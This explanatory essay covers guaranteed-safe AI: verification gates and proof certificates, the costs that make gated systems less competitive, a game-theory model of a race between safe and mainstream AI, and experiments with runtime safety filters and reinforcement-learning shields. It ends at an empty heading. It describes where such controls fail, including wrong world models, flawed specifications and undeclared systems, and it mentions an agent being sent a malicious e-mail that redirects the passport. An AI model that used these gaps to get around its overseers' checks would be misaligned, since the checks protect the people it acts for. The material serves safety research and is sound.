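# How competitive guaranteed-safe AI is, and which domains could adopt it first

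## What a verification gate does and what it competes against

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of designs in which an AI system comes with a mathematical guarantee about the effects of what it does. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined the family. Its seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the UK research agency ARIA funds a programme built on the idea. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a developer can test a system for months and still miss a serious failure. ChatGPT, for example, went through months of evaluation before its release, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day. Makers of aircraft and nuclear plants have to meet strict safety standards before anyone may use their products, and Dalrymple and colleagues want the same for AI systems that could do comparable harm.

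The design has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A *safety specification* defines mathematically which effects are acceptable, often as an upper limit on the probability of harm. A *verifier* is a program that uses the world model to check whether the system, or one particular output, meets the specification. Engineers can combine the three into a *verification gate*, which some authors call a gatekeeper, so that the AI's output takes effect only if the verifier accepts it. Checking takes money and time and reduces capability, and whether anyone will accept those drawbacks depends on what they would otherwise use.

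### One action at the gate

Suppose an AI system runs the fans in a server room, and the specification requires the air to stay below 50 degrees. The room is at 38. To save electricity, the AI proposes switching off two fans for the next five minutes. According to the world model, each stopped fan adds at most 4 degrees over that time, and everything else (busier servers, a hot afternoon) adds at most 3. The verifier calculates the worst case, 38 + 4 + 4 + 3 = 49, and allows the action. With three fans off, the worst case would be 53, and the verifier would block the action.

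This world model gives a ceiling on the temperature rather than a forecast. With two fans off, the room may settle at 41 or at 48, and the model gives only the upper limit. Such a model is a *sound over-approximation*: it allows for everything that can really happen, and for some things that cannot. If every modelled outcome is acceptable, every real one is too. But the gate can also refuse actions that would have been acceptable. Stopping three fans might leave the room at 44, and the gate would still refuse. An overcautious model therefore wastes some electricity, but a model that underestimates the heating, for instance because a stopped fan really adds 7 degrees, makes the guarantee false. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest the same treatment for people, whose behaviour no model predicts well. The world model can list a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier must clear the action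 for each of them.

In the server room, the verifier can do the sum itself. Harder cases require a long search through possible arguments. Because checking a proof is much easier than finding one, the AI or a separate proving program does the search and supplies a *proof certificate*, which the verifier only has to check. Dalrymple and colleagues note that such a checker can be written by humans in a few hundred lines of code. People then need to understand only that code, not the AI's workings or even the proof.

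*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a gate for AI agents that book and pay on someone's behalf. In its example, a travel agency's agent arranges a three-night trip for a family. The contract caps spending at 2,000 euros, allows only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, and lets the passport go only to the consulate. Every call the agent makes must carry a proof that it keeps the contract, written in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. That hotel has no rating on record, so no valid proof exists and the gate refuses. The agent asks for a rating twice and gets a 5 both times. It then finds a hotel rated 8, and the gate releases a booking for 900 euros. Later, an e-mail tells the agent to send the passport to another address, and the gate refuses when the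 agent tries. The gate doesn't need to detect commissions or malicious e-mails, because it checks only whether each call keeps the contract.

What the agent must prove has an exact form. Write D(s, s′) when the world model allows the call to lead from state s to state s′, and C(s′) when s′ complies with the contract. The call is admissible in state s if

(there is some s′ with D(s, s′)) and (for every s′, D(s, s′) implies C(s′)).

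The agent sees only part of the situation, so it has to prove this for every compliant state that fits what it can see. The first half of the formula rules out calls for which the model covers no outcome. Without it, "every outcome complies" would be true of such a call simply because the model lists no outcomes to check, and the call would pass with no guarantee.

*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes a variant in which the certificate is a short cryptographic proof that a verifier can check without seeing the private data it is based on.

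### Checking each output, or the controller in advance

Under the definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a proof can cover either the AI system or its output. A gate that checks each output works with any model, even an opaque and untrusted one, but it must check every action. Engineers can instead verify the controller itself before deployment, by proving that it will meet the specification in every situation the world model allows. The controller can then act without a check on each step, but the proof covers only the version they verified, so they need a new proof after retraining.

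Engineers routinely write specifications for automatic controllers, but *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) stated that current methods could not give strong assurances about how frontier systems behave. Dalrymple and colleagues give a reason to expect that checking outputs will be easier in at least some domains. The rules of chess are far simpler than a program that plays chess well, and a world model good enough to check an AI system's actions may likewise be much simpler than the system that chooses them. They treat this as an empirical question to be settled for each domain.

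In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) combine features of both designs. They verify the software layer through which an AI agent acts, not the AI itself, and they do it once, before deployment. They model the AI as a procedure with no body that may return any action of the permitted type, and prove that the layer emits only permitted effects whichever action it receives. They did this for PocketFlow, a deliberately small framework for building agents. The result also holds for a hostile or far more capable model, because the proof assumes nothing about the model except the type of action it returns.

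In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made a related distinction about AI tools that approved aviation organisations use in their work. EASA (2026) wrote that a tool may not need qualification, the formal process of showing that it is fit for use, if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on an output for safety without such a check, the tool should go through qualification to a level that matches the risk. If that principle becomes general, an output gate could save its owner some of the work of certifying the model behind it.

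### What the guarantee covers

A certificate establishes that an action meets the specification according to the world model, but the model may be inaccurate and the specification may not match what people wanted.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound that accounts for model error. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the proof covers n steps, then the system meets the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. In the server room, with a decision every five minutes, a day has 288 steps. With an ε of one in a thousand, the bound for a single day is about 75 percent, which is too low to be useful. Reducing ε to one in a million gives about 90 percent for a whole year. A long guarantee therefore needs a model that is extremely reliable at each step, which is one reason they suggest short guarantees that the operator must renew. They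 also want monitors that watch for signs of a wrong model and, where simply stopping would be dangerous, a backup controller to take over.

No such formula exists for a bad specification. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match. Every step can then pass the gate even though the trip is unusable. Moon and Varshney describe a third dependency, the machinery around the proof. Their guarantee assumes that every outside effect passes through the verified layer, and that the policy, the proof tool and its compiler are correct. It doesn't cover bugs in the operating system or hardware, or whether the AI tells the truth.

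### Four ways to pay

Earlier work on AI safety distinguished several ways that making a system safe can put it at a disadvantage. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) separated performance, cost and date (how soon a system can exist), each defined relative to competing systems. Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separated lost performance, development effort and delay before deployment. Gated systems need a slightly different list because some tasks never reach the gate.

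The *coverage penalty* is the value of tasks that the gated system cannot take on because nobody can specify or model them. A chatbot that must never give harmful advice is a standard example, because whether advice does harm depends on a huge number of facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about borderline cases of harm.

The *performance penalty* is the loss of quality on tasks that the system does take on. The refusal to stop a third fan is an example. Leike's essay suggests measuring such losses by how much extra computing the safer system needs to match the other one. That works when more computing helps, but no amount of computing will get an action approved if it cannot be shown to be safe using the world model.

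Checking each action also takes time and computing power, the *run-time penalty*. Ciliberto and colleagues note that an agent may fail to find a proof before the situation changes. Their gate lets the agent prove in advance that a call stays safe for a set number of steps. This gives the agent more time, but the proof must cover more possible states and is harder to find. They have machine-checked proofs that the mechanism is sound, but leave measuring its practical overhead to later work. They also warn that evaluators must report completed tasks alongside violations, because a gate that refuses everything has a perfect safety record.

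*Construction cost* is the labour and computing needed to build and maintain the world model, the specification and the proofs. It also includes calendar time, the subject of Kokotajlo's question about dates. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that strong guarantees have required scarce expert labour even for fairly simple software. They expect developers to spread the cost, since a specification and a proof method can be reused for many later systems.

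Reducing one of the four can increase another. Engineers who measure the server room more carefully might find that a stopped fan adds at most 3 degrees instead of 4, and everything else at most 2 instead of 3. The worst case with three fans off is then 38 + 9 + 2 = 49, and the gate allows the third fan to stop. The extra measurement raises the construction cost, and a more detailed model may also take longer to check.

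### The rival decides the result

Where customers may freely use unverified AI, a verified system competes with unconstrained frontier models, and even a small disadvantage can prevent its adoption. Leike argues in his essay that even a 10 percent loss of performance might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch suppliers.

Where no frontier model does the work, as in much of the world, the competitor is the existing operation, run by people or conventional automation. Google's data centres are an early case, similar to the server room. DeepMind (2018) described a system that reads thousands of sensors every five minutes and proposes cooling actions, which the local control system verifies before carrying them out. According to MediaPost's *Google Lets AI Run Data Cooling System For Search, Gmail, YouTube*, the system first checks each action against a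 list of safety constraints set by the operators. Previously, the AI made recommendations and staff carried them out, which took too much of their effort, so the comparison that mattered to Google was with its own operators. These checks only compare instructions with limits. A guarantee in Dalrymple and colleagues' sense would also need a model of what the cooling system does next.

In some domains, rules or professional caution keep unverified AI out, so a gated system competes against having no AI automation at all. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, advises operators of power, water and similar systems that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in those systems. It also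 advises operators to consider first whether an established capability meets their needs. The guidance is voluntary and does not present a verification gate as a way to make such use acceptable. In aviation, EASA's first regulatory proposal on AI prepares for AI that assists people or works alongside them, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). Automation with little or no human intervention appears so far only in EASA's draft guidance. A gated system benefits from such barriers only if the regulator accepts its certificate as grounds for allowing its use.

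A hypothetical example shows how much a gated system's value depends on what it competes against. A plant spends $1 million a year on electricity for cooling. An unconstrained model would cut the whole bill by 30 percent. The gated system can handle only the part of the plant that accounts for 80 percent of the bill, and would cut that portion by 25 percent. Building the gate costs $400,000, spread over five years.

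| Dollars per year | Unconstrained model | Gated system | Operators alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity saved | 300,000 | 200,000 | 0 |
| Running the AI | −20,000 | −20,000 | 0 |
| Checking each action | 0 | −10,000 | 0 |
| Building the gate | 0 | −80,000 | 0 |
| Net gain | 280,000 | 90,000 | 0 |

The gated system is worth $190,000 a year less than the unconstrained model and $90,000 a year more than the operators. If the rules bar unverified AI from the plant, the unconstrained model is not an option and the gated system is the best choice available. Coverage accounts for $60,000 of the $190,000 gap, performance for $40,000, run-time checking for $10,000 and construction for $80,000. Sharing the construction cost among many similar plants could therefore close less than half of the gap.

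The table leaves out the accidents that a gate is meant to prevent. If a cooling failure would cost the plant $5 million, the gated system is worth more than the unconstrained model once it lowers the yearly chance of failure by more than 3.8 percentage points. An owner who does not have to pay for damage to others will require a larger reduction than the public would.

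## A game-theory model of how much value safe AI must keep

The owner of a cooling plant can choose a gated system without considering what other plants do, but a developer of frontier AI has to consider its rivals, because one that accepts no such limits may take the lead. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of ARIA's programme, models this problem as a small two-player game. The model can be used to calculate what share of AI's value a safe approach must keep before two rivals could rationally agree to follow it.

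### The set-up

Each player chooses once between safe design and mainstream AI. Safe design means using superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees, until those systems have made the world resilient enough for unrestricted AI. One player wins the race, and the winner's type of AI determines the outcome for both. An accident leaves both with nothing.

| Quantity | Value |
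|---|---|
| Chance of an accident with safe design | 0.6% |
| Chance of an accident with mainstream AI | 50% |
| Chance that a lone safe player wins the race | 5% |
| Share of value the loser keeps if mainstream AI wins | 10% |
| Share of value the loser keeps if safe design wins | 99% |
| Yearly discount rate | 5.33% |

Two players who make the same choice have equal chances of winning. An accident is worth 0, and winning with mainstream AI without an accident is worth 1.

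These are assumptions more than estimates. Dalrymple chose 50 percent as the "least confident" probability for a yes-or-no event. The discount rate is the US federal funds rate at the time of writing. The loser keeps 99 percent under safe design because Dalrymple defines it as multilateral, so the winner shares the benefits.

### What a temporary restriction costs

Suppose unconstrained AI would earn the same profit every year forever. Safe design earns only a fraction α₀ of that profit for the first T years, and all of it afterwards. α₀ therefore combines the four penalties of a gated system in one number. A pound that arrives in t years is worth γᵗ pounds today, where γ = 1/1.0533, or about 0.949. Adding up the discounted profits shows that the years after T hold a fraction γᵀ of the total value and the first T years hold the other 1 − γᵀ. Safe design therefore keeps

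α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ.

For the outcome of a successful programme, Dalrymple assumes T = 10 years and α₀ = 16.9 percent. Since γ¹⁰ is about 0.595, the first decade holds about 40.5 percent of the value, and

α = 0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595 = 0.663.

A developer can give up five-sixths of the profit for ten years and still keep about 66 percent of the total value, nearly all of it from the years after the restriction ends. An eleventh year of restriction would lower α by 2.5 percentage points, and α₀ would have to rise by about 6 points to offset that.

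### Four payoffs and two stable outcomes

The expected payoffs follow from α and the table of parameters:

- If both choose safe design, each gets 0.994 × (0.5 × 0.663 + 0.5 × 0.657) = 0.66.
- A safe player facing a mainstream rival gets 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.663 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.08.
- A mainstream player facing a safe rival gets 0.95 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.657 = 0.51.
- If both choose mainstream AI, each gets 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.28.

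| Own choice | Rival chooses safe design | Rival chooses mainstream AI |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream AI | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each player does better by matching its rival: safe design yields 0.66 rather than 0.51 against a safe rival, and mainstream AI yields 0.28 rather than 0.08 against a mainstream one. The game therefore has two *Nash equilibria*, both safe or both mainstream, in which neither player gains by switching alone. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, racing would be the better reply to either choice, even though both players would prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing.

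Mutual safety pays more than twice as much as mutual racing, but a player who trusts the other and is wrong ends up with 0.08. If p is the probability that the rival chooses safe design, then safe design is worth choosing only when

0.66p + 0.08(1 − p) > 0.51p + 0.28(1 − p),

which means p must exceed about 57 percent. A player who puts the odds at fifty-fifty will race.

Proof certificates might provide some of the missing trust. Dalrymple hopes that the programme's tools will eventually let developers check certificates from each other's AI systems. A certificate can show that a declared system complies, but it can't rule out that the owner also has an undeclared system.

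### How much value is enough

For safe design to be the best reply to safe design, its payoff must exceed what a lone mainstream player gets:

0.989α > 0.475 + 0.049α, so α > 0.505.

A player who leaves the safe agreement will almost certainly win, but trades a future worth α for a 50 percent chance of one worth 1. To prevent this, α, the share of value that safe AI keeps, must be slightly higher than the chance that mainstream AI avoids an accident. The loser's 10 percent doesn't affect this threshold, and the 5 percent chance that a lone safe player wins barely does.

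Discounting alone can meet the condition. With T = 10 and α₀ = 0, α is still 0.595. Two players could earn nothing from AI for a decade, and in the model neither would gain by breaking the agreement. With no income at all, the agreement holds for restrictions of up to about 13 years. Beyond that, the income needed rises quickly:

| Length of the restriction | Lowest α₀ at which mutual safety is stable |
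|---|---|
| 10 years | 0% |
| 15 years | 9% |
| 20 years | 23% |
| 30 years | 37% |
| No end | 51% |

The model's result therefore depends much more on how long the restriction lasts than on how competitive gated AI is. A gated system that stays restricted permanently must earn about half of what unconstrained AI earns, but one with a credible ten-year limit needs no profit at all. Competitiveness matters less if the restriction is short, but the model can't show that gated AI is competitive.

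Dalrymple's thesis argues that a cooperative equilibrium becomes possible if researchers agree that the safe path takes less than 15 years and yields more than 5 percent of unconstrained AI's value along the way, though the programme later doubted that this consensus would arrive in time. The thesis's diagram puts current perception at 30 years and 3 percent. That gives an α of 0.23, so each player would get less from mutual safety than the 0.28 from mutual racing, a situation Dalrymple calls deadlock. In the diagram, a successful programme moves perception to 13 years and 6 percent, where α is 0.54 and the game is a stag hunt.

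The two thresholds are approximate. At exactly 15 years and 5 percent, α is 0.486, which is slightly too low to avoid a prisoner's dilemma. To avoid it, the restriction has to end within about 14 years if α₀ stays at 5 percent, or α₀ has to reach about 9 percent if the restriction lasts 15 years.

### Accident risk, sharing and deadlines

The model's results depend heavily on the assumed accident probability of 50 percent. If the other parameters stay fixed and the probability drops below about 34 percent, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. At 15 percent, safe design would have to keep about 86 percent of the value, and with α₀ at 16.9 percent the restriction could last less than four years.

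The result also depends on the discount rate. A player who discounts the future at 10 percent a year faces a prisoner's dilemma even at Dalrymple's preferred point of ten years and 16.9 percent. Dalrymple tests accident risk at a discount rate of 1 percent, which he describes as suited to the distant future. At that rate, the prisoner's dilemma ends at an accident probability of about 9 percent, because a decade of lost profit matters little to such a patient player.

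One assumption makes the model harder on safe design than it need be. On its payoff scale, an accident is no worse than earning nothing from AI, but many people who worry about accidents have human extinction in mind. A LessWrong essay, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, shows how much this matters in a simpler game where the alternative to building is a pause. Let W be the gain from winning, D the loss from disaster and q the probability of disaster. Building alone is worse than a mutual pause when

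(1 − q)W − qD < 0, or q > W/(W + D).

If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 percent risk is enough to make the pause stable. In Dalrymple's model, scoring an accident at −1 instead of 0 similarly lowers the crossover from 34 percent to about 17 percent, and scoring it at −9 lowers it to about 4 percent. A commenter on the essay objects that a leader who expects advanced AI to extend their own life may value winning far more than this calculation assumes.

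Other assumptions are too favorable to safe design, whose payoff depends heavily on the winner sharing the gains. If the loser kept only 10 percent under safe design, as under mainstream AI, α would have to exceed about 0.88, and the baseline game would become a prisoner's dilemma. At the baseline α of 0.66, the loser has to keep at least 49 percent. An agreement to use verified systems would therefore also need credible terms for dividing the gains, which a verification gate does not provide.

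The model also assumes that the restriction ends on schedule and that unrestricted AI is then safe. If the restriction could instead either end after ten years or never end, then with α₀ at 16.9 percent, players need to be at least 68 percent confident that it will end. This assumption is probably the weakest point in the argument, because the ten-year figure depends on safeguarded systems becoming good enough to defend the world against rogue AI, and nobody has done anything comparable.

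### Where later models agree

Several later models reach the same division between two kinds of game, though most compare faster and slower development rather than verified and unverified systems. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let two equal countries choose a baseline or an accelerated path. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a shared risk cost c. A country on the baseline path beats an accelerating rival with probability x, which is below one half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

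(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

and has two equilibria if c is larger. What matters is again whether the expected gain from getting ahead exceeds the shared danger.

Abraham and colleagues also add income earned before anyone succeeds. In each round a country earns C if both stay on the baseline path, or F if it alone accelerates, and p is the chance that the race continues for another round. If each country sticks to one strategy throughout, their condition for stable cooperation rearranges to

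c − (0.5 − x)(A − B) > (F − C) × p/(1 − p).

The last factor is the expected number of rounds before the race ends. If safe systems earn less, the shared danger must outweigh both the advantage of coming first and all the income lost before the race ends. This closely resembles the trade-off between α₀ and T in Dalrymple's model, where a long wait also hurts a safe approach that earns less.

In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of it. A firm's profit grows at rate a with its own capability and shrinks at rate b with its rival's. Three cases follow, depending on the effective hazard, a single number that summarises the danger of racing:

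- Below (1 − g)(a − b), firms race, and they cannot sustain a permanent joint slowdown.
- From there up to (1 − g)a, both racing and keeping pace with safety are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)a, keeping pace with safety remains an equilibrium, but racing at all times does not.

With a = 2, b = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety knowledge advances at 0.9 of top speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger can support restraint. Faster safety research has the same effect as a shorter restriction in Dalrymple's model. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new models for a while before deploying them, because a firm can then build a lead before its rival responds.

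Katzke and Futerman (2024) likewise describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), conditions for cooperation can appear once the model includes cumulative existential risk. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) is the exception. It defines each country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. If work on alignment slows capability growth, the result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries cut alignment to the minimum. But this formula omits the risk of a disaster that hits both countries, which is what makes restraint worthwhile in the other models.

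### Unequal players, more players and real people

Symmetric two-player races are standard in this literature, according to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), although the real race may also include private companies and smaller states. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) instead model an asymmetric race in which one country leads, the other lags, and each decides whether to race or pause. In their model, racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure they take from expert surveys.

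Their formulas show how a lead can break an agreement. In a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty about the technology, two equal countries will each match the other's pause once they consider losing control at least 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good. If one country has a lead that would win it an even race 88 percent of the time, it pauses whatever its rival does once that ratio passes about 1.4. The trailing country matches a pause only when the ratio reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the trailing country races, an outcome that Dalrymple's symmetric model can't produce. The developer in second place may therefore be the most likely to abandon a pact on verified AI.

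Trust is also harder with more players. Suppose Dalrymple's payoffs stay the same and one defector is enough to ruin the agreement. To choose safety, a player facing two independent rivals must think each about 75 percent likely to do the same. With nine rivals, that rises to 94 percent.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three competing labs. In his illustrative calibration, racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. A common rule on how much computing power labs spend on research would lengthen this period to 69 months and cut the probability to about 4 percent. If only one lab follows the rule, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. If every lab must spend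 a quarter of its computing power on safety, with no limit on speed, the probability of catastrophe is still 54 percent.

All these models also assume that players respond to risk according to the payoffs. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested this with 338 people who raced in pairs over repeated rounds. An unsafe move brought faster progress and more money but raised the player's risk of losing everything after winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Players in the 90 percent group were not statistically significantly less likely to choose unsafe moves than those in the 60 percent group. The best predictor of an unsafe move was an unsafe move by the rival in the previous round, and players who were behind took more risks than those ahead.

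The findings about rivals and falling behind come from exploratory analyses, and the risk in the experiment fell on one player instead of everyone. Even so, these findings give a reason to doubt that developers would change course once the estimated accident risk crossed 34 percent or any other calculated threshold, because they may respond more to what they see their rivals doing.

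## Experiments on what controllers lose when actions must be verified

In Dalrymple's game, α₀, the share of profit that safe AI keeps while the restriction lasts, is an assumption. Control engineers have measured two of the factors that determine it, the performance penalty and the run-time penalty, on simulated robots, vehicles and aircraft. The tasks are far smaller than those frontier developers' products handle, but the experiments show what causes the losses and how engineers can reduce them.

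### Keeping a way back to safety

A gate for a moving machine can't just check that the next position is safe. An aircraft may be clear of all others now and still be unable to turn in time to avoid a collision. In the *Simplex architecture*, an older design, engineers pair a capable but unverified controller with a backup controller that they have proved safe, and a decision module switches to the backup before it is too late. Proving the backup safe is hard when the physics is nonlinear. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed that requirement. Their decision module always stores a plan that it has already checked, and each step runs as follows:

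1. The advanced controller proposes one command.
2. The backup controller extends it into a plan that starts with this command and then brings the machine to safety.
3. The decision module checks the plan against the world model. If the plan passes, it replaces the stored one.
4. If the plan fails, or the check takes too long, the module keeps the old plan.
5. The machine carries out the first command of the stored plan.

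A plan passes only if it is *permanently safe*, meaning that every state it leads to is acceptable under every disturbance the model allows, even if the machine repeats the plan's last command forever. Safety then follows by induction, because the module only replaces one permanently safe plan with another, so neither controller has to be correct. The module also never interferes if the advanced controller proposes only commands from which recovery is possible, the backup finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan.

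In one test, 12 simulated robots each crossed a circle to the opposite side. The module rejected 10 plans, but every robot arrived, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, just above the minimum allowed distance of 1.7. For seven robots, a check that allowed for sensor errors took about 1.5 milliseconds on a laptop, and one that allowed for disturbances took about 2 milliseconds. The robots received a new command every 300 milliseconds, so checking used less than 1 percent of the available time.

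A harder test used F-16 aircraft flying towards each other. Mehmood and colleagues built the backup from neural networks based on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass within 175 feet, inside the 500-foot limit for a near collision. The gate, set to 1,500 feet, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but the networks alone caused wide detours and kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart. The gated system let them pass at 1,600 feet and fly more directly, because checking each plan let it use space that a cautious rule wasted.

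The gate also kept 15 aircraft apart in a system with 240 state variables, but here the time needed to run the simulations could become a serious problem. The laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, and each aircraft needed a new command every two seconds. If one processor simulated all 15 in turn, it could simulate only about 7 seconds of flight before the next command was due, and crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. A real system would need faster code or many processors, or it would often run out of time and fall back on its stored plan.

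### What time on the backup costs

Let f be the share of time that the backup is in control, V_A the value the advanced controller produces per hour, and V_B the value the backup produces. The gated system then produces

V = (1 − f)·V_A + f·V_B.

Suppose a warehouse robot moves 100 crates an hour under an AI controller and 40 under a slow backup. The gate lets the AI drive only if the robot could still brake before reaching the nearest person. The robot travels at 2 metres per second and its brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second, so it stops within 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 metre. If the distance to the nearest person is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 metres, the backup drives 10 percent of the time and the robot moves 94 crates an hour.

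A more cautious world model allows for a sensor error of 1 metre and a wet floor, which halves the braking and doubles the stopping distance to 2 metres. The gate now requires 3 metres, so f rises to 30 percent and output falls by 12 crates to 82. If the floor is dry and the sensor accurate, those 12 crates are lost only because of the model's cautious assumptions. The owner could recover them by measuring the floor and the sensor more precisely, or by building a backup that moves 80 crates an hour.

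The formula assumes that the backup controller only slows the work down, but the backup can also undo the work. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, simulated a robot that had to travel down a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway swept through at twice the robot's top speed. The backup controller drove the robot into a side pocket, where it could hide. They also simulated a car on a five-lane highway and compared three gates on both tasks.

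One gate uses a *barrier function*, a function h of the state that is positive when the machine is safely recoverable and zero at the edge of that region. In its simplest form, the gate requires

dh/dt ≥ −k·h, with k > 0,

so h may fall quickly when the margin is large but must stop falling as it approaches zero. The gate releases the command closest to the proposed one that meets this condition. *Model predictive shielding* instead simulates one step of the main controller followed by a retreat, and orders the retreat at once if that combination is unsafe. An algorithm named gatekeeper tries many possible moments for the retreat and lets the main controller continue if any of them works.

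| Gate | Hallway: main controller's command kept | Hallway: goal reached | Hallway: ms per check | Highway: main controller's command kept | Highway: ms per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function | 28.8% | No | 10.3 | 60.8% | 27.9 |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 1.3 | 67.5% | 2.6 |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 10.9 | 100% | 3.6 |
| gatekeeper, run in parallel | 87.5% | Yes | 1.3 | 100% | 3.0 |

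If reaching the goal is worth 1 and hiding is worth 0, the formula predicts a value of 0.55 for model predictive shielding in the hallway. The actual value was 0, because the robot returned to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached and lost its progress. The gatekeeper algorithm reached the goal with the same backup, world model and safety rule. The figures average only five trials for each task, but they show that a better search can make a useless gated system useful. When run in parallel, the better search took 1.3 of the 100 milliseconds available in the hallway, no longer than the simple one.

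However, no search can make up for a weak backup. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that a Simplex design lets the advanced controller operate only within the region from which engineers can prove that the backup recovers. They therefore switch between several backups to enlarge that region.

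### Blocking unsafe actions while a system learns

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from rewards. A *shield* sits between the learner and its surroundings and blocks or replaces unsafe actions. Let m(s) be the lowest probability of eventual disaster that any behaviour can achieve from state s. The classical shield allows action a only if it leaves that probability unchanged:

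Σ P(s′ | s, a)·m(s′) = m(s), summed over the possible next states s′.

If disaster is avoidable from s, then m(s) = 0, and the shield blocks every action that carries any unavoidable risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this restricts an agent. On a grid of 15 cells with slippery floors and a pit, an agent that maximised only reward fell into the pit with probability 12.5 percent. This already met a limit of 20 percent, but the classical shield allowed only 2 percent of the agent's actions. A new shield built from a log of the agent's behaviour allowed 97 percent and still guaranteed the limit. With the limit at 10 percent, which the agent did not meet without a shield, the new shield allowed 20 percent of its actions.

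The results depend as much on the agent as on the shield. On a drone-delivery grid of 315 cells, the classical shield allowed 99 percent of the actions of an agent trained to be careful, but only 16 percent of those of a reward-seeking agent. A popular looser shield tolerates a small extra risk at each step, but gives no guarantee over the whole run. In a power-management task, it blocked none of the reward-seeking agent's actions, and the agent failed 48 percent of the time, when the limit was 1 percent.

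Heck and colleagues also prove that no shield can both guarantee a limit on the probability of disaster and allow every behaviour that respects the limit. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot into one of two rooms, each with one safe action and one that certainly causes a crash, and the specification allows a 50 percent chance of a crash. A robot that would crash in only one room complies, but a robot that would crash in both does not. The shield can't distinguish them because it has information only about the room the robot enters. To guarantee the limit, it has to block the crash in at least one room, so it also interferes with a robot that would crash only in that room and therefore complies.

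This result matters beyond grids because many proposed specifications for guaranteed-safe AI limit the probability of harm. A gate that evaluates actions one at a time, without information about what the AI would have done in other circumstances, loses some performance even with a perfect world model. Engineers can avoid this particular loss by verifying the whole controller in advance.

During training, a shield can also improve results. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent had to reach a goal without slipping into lava. The shielded agent earned high rewards early in training and had few accidents, while the unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested systems that learn from recorded data. Shielded learners needed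 less data to reach the same performance as unshielded ones, and did equally well when data was plentiful. A shield provides information about danger that the learner would otherwise have to learn from accidents, so it helps most when data is scarce.

The opposite can happen when a gate replaces each unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Many unsafe proposals lead to the same safe action and earn the same reward, so the learner can't tell which proposal was closer to acceptable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this problem action aliasing. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the size of the correction.

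### A world model that misses an obstacle

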